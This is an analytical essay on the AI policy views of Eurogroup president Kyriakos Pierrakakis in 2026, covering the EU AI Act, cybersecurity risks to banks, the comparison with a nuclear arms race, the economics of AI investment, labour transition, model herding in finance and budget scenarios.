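In March 2026 he argued, about the EU's rules on crypto-assets, that innovation needs trust. In the August interview with the ECB's supervisors, he said that simplification "cannot mean weakening safeguards" and that trust comes from the quality of rules and their supervision, not from the number of rules. He also said that every requirement should have a clear purpose and that authorities should treat similar risks alike. He was talking about banks, whose customers may withdraw their money if they lose confidence,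 so the argument does not automatically apply to a company that sells translation software. It applies more easily to the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets a loan.

Crypto-assets also show that a trusted rulebook is not enough to create a European market leader. In Paris, Pierrakakis said that 95% of stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency, are tied to the dollar and less than 1% to the euro, although Europe has had detailed rules for these tokens for some time. The dollar's dominance in world finance accounts for much of this gap. Pierrakakis proposed issuing a digital euro as public infrastructure, letting private companies innovate around it, and continuing to adapt the rules.

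### Capital, fragmentation or rules

Gramegna cites survey research in which 43% of American workers said in early 2026 that they used generative AI for their work, compared with 26 to 36% in the European countries surveyed. The highest European figure was seven percentage points below the American one, a smaller gap than the ten points between the highest and lowest European countries. Use by companies varies even more. In 2025 Danish firms were about eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones. The AI Act cannot explain a difference of that size, because it is the same in both countries and its main high-risk duties had not started when Eurostat collected the figures.

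But Pierrakakis's own diagnosis does not explain why AI use differs between European countries either. A Danish firm and a Romanian firm face the same fragmented single market, and neither needs venture capital to subscribe to a chatbot. As in Greece, skills and the kind of work a firm does are more likely causes. The scale deficit explains why Europe has few large AI companies, but it does much less to explain why many European firms do not use the AI already on sale.

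The evidence supports Pierrakakis better on production. Alex Petropoulos, who co-wrote the scenario Europe 2031, told WIRED Greece in September 2026 that Europe has 5% of the world's computing power for AI and America 80%. Data centres need capital, energy and building permits, and the AI Act has little to do with any of these. The weakness is also older than the Act. In February 2020, four years before the law existed, the Brussels think-tank Bruegel complained in *Europe may be the world’s AI referee, but referees don’t win* that little European AI was ready for companies to adopt. It blamed the EU for caring more about writing the rules than about winning the game. Pierrakakis's three options resemble this argument.

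Critics of the Act still have a case. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’Europa, le regole e la corsa frenata all’innovazione tech* (2026) objects that the Act's logic is to manage risk rather than create value, which is close to what Pierrakakis said in Copenhagen about a risk-managed economy. The prospect of new duties can also discourage founders and investors long before the duties begin, and adoption surveys would not detect companies that were never founded. The size of this effect is hard to know.

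The Act's defenders make two arguments. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, said in April 2026 that its guardrails build trust. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) says Europe also hopes to attract investors with rules that may be stricter than American ones but are the same in every member state, whereas US laws vary from state to state. Pierrakakis should find the second argument hard to dismiss, because he wants one law for 27 countries in almost every other area. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) goes further and identifies the lack of common international rules as the real problem.

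In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Raluca Csernatoni (2025) of the think-tank Carnegie Europe warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of standards, and argues that technological sovereignty requires more investment and European digital infrastructure. Pierrakakis agrees with her about investment, and his remarks on bank safeguards suggest some sympathy on oversight, but he would be choosier about which infrastructure to build. The European Parliament's researchers take a position near his. In *Making Europe an AI continent*, Niestadt (2025) writes that regulation alone cannot make the EU a technological leader, but still calls the Act a milestone.

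Pierrakakis is among those who blame Europe's technology gap mainly on a lack of capital and on fragmentation. His support for strong supervisors and common rules puts him closer to the AI Act's defenders than his remark about a risk-managed economy suggests, though he agrees with its critics that every requirement should be justified. If he applied his banking argument to the Act, he would probably keep the safeguards, cut duplicate paperwork and press the 27 national authorities that enforce much of the law to interpret it consistently. He has not said whether he would also have delayed the high-risk duties.

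## AI as a danger and an economic shock, July to December 2026

Through the spring of 2026, Pierrakakis argued mostly that Europe would suffer from having too little AI. By July he was also worried about what AI could do to Europe's banks. iefimerida.gr's *Πιερρακάκης στο POLITICO* (2026), a summary of his POLITICO interview, reported that he had put AI and cybersecurity on the agenda for the Eurogroup meeting on 9 July.

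Cybersecurity concerns finance ministries because an attack can put a bank in serious trouble even if its loans are sound. If an attack stops a bank's payments for several days, customers try to withdraw their money and other banks wait for the sums it owes them. Attackers often get in through software flaws, and large banks run a lot of old software. An AI model that finds these flaws faster than the bank's staff can fix them makes this familiar kind of attack easier and more frequent.

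In the same week, at the Economist conference on 8 July, he also said Europe had to integrate faster and invest more decisively in technology to stay competitive, according to Cyprus Mail's *Eurogroup chief backs digital euro rollout by 2029* (2026). Competitiveness and security conflict to some extent, since a bank that hurries to adopt AI also acquires more software to defend.

Financial regulators soon made the same risk a priority. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the G20 countries' regulators, wrote to the G20 about AI. Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, reported that Bailey wanted countries to strengthen their cybersecurity and do more to fix weaknesses in advance. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise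 (or fall)* quotes him as calling cyber risk "the most immediate concern" that the newest models raise for finance.

### Athens and the auditors

On 1 October, in conversation with Thomas Friedman at the Athens Democracy Forum, Pierrakakis extended the warning from banks to governments. He said AI can find weaknesses in systems at unprecedented speed and scale, while states all over the world still run on old digital infrastructure. He mentioned one proposed answer, using AI to protect against AI, but said it also required strong rules of governance, Skai.gr reported.

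Defensive AI works because a model that can find a flaw for an intruder can also find it for the owner, who may then repair it first. But the owner has to fix every serious flaw, because an intruder needs only one. Repairs are slow on old systems, whose suppliers may have stopped supporting them. A complete list of a tax office's unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to a criminal, so somebody has to decide who may run the tool, who sees the results and who approves the changes. Pierrakakis has a particular reason to care, because an intruder who gets into one of the linked registers he promoted as digital minister could reach several others.

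When asked whether governments focus too much on AI's risks, Pierrakakis answered with his complaint about vocabulary rather than a yes or no, according to Φεσσά. He also said that experts discuss the risks at length but nobody has yet built an adequate framework for governing them. In his view, technology changes exponentially, people think linearly, and politics is slower still.

He concluded that no state is big enough to manage AI alone and called for a global governance framework in which Europe has a seat and is not only a regulator. Bailey's letter supports his view that governance is lacking. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, Bailey found that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop and release the most advanced models. PYMNTS interprets this as a call for regulators to ensure that developers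 test models before release, instead of relying on banks to contain the risks afterwards. This is more specific than Pierrakakis's proposal in Athens. It would also be awkward for Europe, because most of the companies that would have to do the testing are American or Chinese.

On 12 November he made a similar point to a gathering of internal auditors, saying that AI strengthens auditing but that auditors must also audit the AI. An auditor who used to check a sample of invoices can use AI to check all of them. But a system that misses one type of fraud will probably miss it every time, and staff who trust it may stop checking for themselves. Auditors can test the system by mixing known frauds into the data and counting how many it catches.

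### The London speech and the arms-race comparison

Pierrakakis gave his fullest account of AI's dangers at London Business School on 30 November 2026. News 24/7 gives the title as "Frontier AI: Global Governance, Political Economy and Financial Stability". The Eurogroup released the speech the next day, and The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026) quotes it in English, so the speech's main phrases are more reliable than the translated ones from Athens.

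He said that AI combines "the race to the moon" with a "democratised nuclear arms race". By "democratised" he meant that companies, smaller organisations and possibly "malicious individuals" could gain capabilities that once required the resources of a state.

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for the rivalry between governments. Those that fear falling behind have a reason to press on with AI even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. The comparison also holds because a small group could use AI to do damage out of proportion to its size, for example by shutting down a payment system.

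The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weaker on control. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible for inspectors to count, whereas anyone can copy a model's files once they are public. Training the most advanced models is a partial exception, because it takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which governments can monitor. So a few companies control the development of AI much as a few states controlled the bomb, but its use spreads more like ordinary software.

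Deterrence does not work well for AI either. It depends on knowing who attacked and being able to strike back, and a state can do neither when the hacker is anonymous. On the other hand, AI can help a bank repair its systems before anyone breaks in, whereas there is no good defence against a large nuclear attack. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also useful in hospitals and tax offices. Most of its uses are harmless or beneficial, and Pierrakakis wants more of them, which rules out a simple ban on possession.

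Unlike the government-funded race to the moon, AI has no obvious finish line, and private companies pay for most of it. A country that comes second can still gain a lot by using what others have built. Comparing AI to a moon race also suggests moving fast, while comparing it to an arms race usually suggests restraint. Pierrakakis wants investment and governance together, but the comparison explains his alarm better than it explains how to do both.

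Pierrakakis is not known to have commented publicly on misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), loss of human control or a slowdown in AI development.

### Investment before returns

Most of the London speech was about economics. Τρεμούλης reported that Pierrakakis said people understand what AI can do much better than they understand its economic consequences. He divided those consequences into three shocks that have begun together but will run at different speeds. Companies are already investing heavily, but higher productivity may take much longer. The effects on who gains and loses may become a political problem before the benefits have spread through the economy.

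He asked his audience to suppose that investment comes five years before the full productivity gains. In those years, economies could face more expensive credit, strained power grids and labour market upheaval without the income meant to justify them. Governments therefore cannot count on future productivity to pay for current commitments, he said.

The investment shock affects governments mainly through interest rates. The largest technology companies are raising and spending sums that Pierrakakis compared to national infrastructure programmes, and they draw on the same pool of world savings as governments. In Bangkok he had already named this demand as one cause of higher bond yields, and it affects even finance ministries with no AI projects. The companies also compete for electricity, construction and skilled workers. Pierrakakis pointed out that AI may seem immaterial but runs on physical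 infrastructure, and that power prices and grid capacity will increasingly decide where companies build it. This puts Europe at a disadvantage because its energy is already expensive.

He also distinguished AI's long-term value from the price of AI shares, and compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom. The internet transformed the economy, but many investors who bought internet shares at the peak in 2000 lost most of their money. According to City AM, Bailey warned that a similar fall now could cost investors trillions of dollars and force them to act on their holdings of bonds and other assets, which would set off a chain reaction. European households would share the losses, because so much of their savings goes to American markets.

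This makes one of his remedies riskier than it sounds. In London he again called for Europe to mobilise its savings and join up its capital markets, partly so that it can build its own AI. If he succeeds, more Europeans will own shares in AI companies during a boom that he compares to the dot-com years. The plan is still sensible if people hold a variety of investments for decades, but the timing matters a lot for anyone who has to sell soon after a crash.

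### Slow productivity and "mass transition"

Pierrakakis had said in Athens that technological change now takes months or even weeks, yet in London he expected productivity to rise slowly. The two statements are compatible because a model can improve in a month, but a company needs much longer to change who does what. He said that giving employees access to AI tools is not the same as redesigning an organisation around those tools. Greek public services that only put their forms online had the same problem.

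Philip Lane, who sits on the European Central Bank's executive board, found in *AI and the euro area economy* that AI was spreading rapidly among the euro area's firms and workers and that digital investment was rising, but that the effects on total productivity, employment and inflation were still limited and uncertain. These findings fit the lag that Pierrakakis describes, but they would also fit an economy in which AI never raised productivity much, so they don't settle how large the eventual gain will be. The five years in his speech are a supposition, not a forecast. Companies may well adapt sooner, because recent models can take on whole tasks that earlier ones could only assist with.

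Pierrakakis said that AI could either close Europe's productivity gap with the United States or widen it. Bankingnews.gr's *Πιερρακάκης* (2026) reported that he saw risks in failing to adopt AI as well as in adopting it. He asked for an explicit strategy for adoption across the economy. This addresses a weakness that the scale deficit does not explain, which is that so many European firms do not use the AI already on sale.

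He thought the challenge for jobs might be "mass transition" rather than mass unemployment. AI can affect highly skilled work as well as routine tasks, so people in well-paid professions may also have to move to different jobs. Schools and universities would have to prepare people to retrain several times over a longer working life.

Lane's findings are consistent with the first half of this claim, since mass unemployment would show up in the employment total. They cannot confirm the second half, because total employment stays the same if 100,000 accountants lose their jobs and 100,000 other people find work as carers and electricians. To test for mass transition, a government would need to follow individual workers and record how long they were out of work, what they did next and how much they earned.

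Transition and unemployment are also more closely linked than his phrase implies. Suppose one worker in 20 had to change occupation and each spent six months unemployed between jobs. If they all moved within one year, they would raise the unemployment rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points that year. If the moves were spread evenly over ten years, the rate would be only 0.25 points higher during that period. Mass transition therefore avoids mass unemployment only if it happens slowly enough or workers find new jobs quickly enough.

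It would also be expensive for the state. During those six months a worker pays less tax and may collect benefits and need training, and the next job may pay less than the last. The profits from the software that replaced the old job may go to a company in California, where a European finance minister has trouble taxing them. This is probably the strongest link between the distributional shock and his complaint that Europe buys back what its own inventors could have sold.

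### When banks use similar models

Pierrakakis said that the financial system would pay for AI and be "itself transformed" by it. Banks can use AI to decide who gets a loan, manage risk and detect fraud. He worried that if many banks rely on similar models and data, their decisions will become faster and more alike, and the system could become "collectively more fragile" even if each bank has improved.

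Suppose, for example, that ten banks lend to office developers and that each bank's model has a 5% chance of overlooking a fall in office prices. If the models err independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten trillion, but if all ten banks use the same model, it is one in 20. The real chance is somewhere in between, because banks have always shared some data and followed some of the same fashions. But a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see the same 5% in both cases and might not notice the difference.

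Once prices start to fall, similar models can push them down further. Normally some banks sell while others buy because the lower price attracts them. If every model recommends selling at once, there are few buyers, so the price drops further and the models recommend more selling. Human traders panic together too, but usually over hours or days, which gives a central bank time to step in.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reached a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model, which works out what each participant will do given what the others are likely to do. They found that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying weaknesses that finance already has, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash. This happens partly because AI systems act quickly and use the same data, and partly because each institution often benefits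 in a crisis from doing what the others are doing. The result supports the mechanism Pierrakakis described, but it is theoretical and does not show that AI has already made European banks behave more alike. To check that, supervisors would need to know which models each bank uses and for which decisions.

His own banking policy could add to the problem. He wants larger banks that operate across borders, and if mergers leave Europe with fewer banks, it will also have fewer independent judgements about risk. A European AI industry might help slightly by giving banks more suppliers, although models trained on much the same data can make the same mistakes whoever sells them.

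### AI in the budget

Pierrakakis's most practical proposal in London was that finance ministries should include "alternative AI scenarios" in their medium-term budget plans. Bankingnews.gr reported that he wanted central banks to do the same in their economic scenarios and assessments of financial stability. He had said in Berlin in September that governments' room to spend or cut taxes would be "increasingly limited", with defence, ageing and climate change adding to the pressure, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurogroup sets goals amid economic hurdles of inflation, ageing and AI* (2026).

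Public debt shows why one forecast is not enough. If a government's budget is balanced before interest payments, its debt grows at the rate of interest, so the ratio of debt to GDP is multiplied each year by (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate). Growth here is nominal, so it includes inflation. The table starts from a debt of 100% of GDP. Its numbers are illustrative and are not Pierrakakis's.

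| Scenario | Growth | Interest | Debt after 5 years | Debt after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak growth | 2% | 3% | 105% | 110% |
| Middle case | 3% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong growth | 4% | 3% | 95% | 91% |
| Late gains | 2% for five years, then 4% | 3% | 105% | 100% |
| Late gains, dearer credit | 2% for five years, then 4% | 3.5% | 108% | 105% |

A difference of two percentage points in annual growth changes debt by nearly 20% of GDP after a decade. The last two rows use the five-year lag from his speech. When the gains arrive late, the government spends the second five years paying off the debt it added in the first five. If the investment boom has also raised interest rates by half a percentage point, the government ends the decade with more debt than it started with, even though AI eventually delivered strong growth. For a country that owes 150% of GDP, all these changes would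 be 50% larger.

In practice, higher market rates would raise a government's interest bill gradually, as it replaces old bonds with new ones. The budget before interest would not stay balanced, because AI could reduce the tax collected on wages and increase spending on training and benefits.

If AI makes legal advice and software much cheaper, people will get more of both but may spend hardly any more euros on them. Governments collect taxes and owe debts in euros, so a large rise in productivity could help public finances less than a finance minister might hope.
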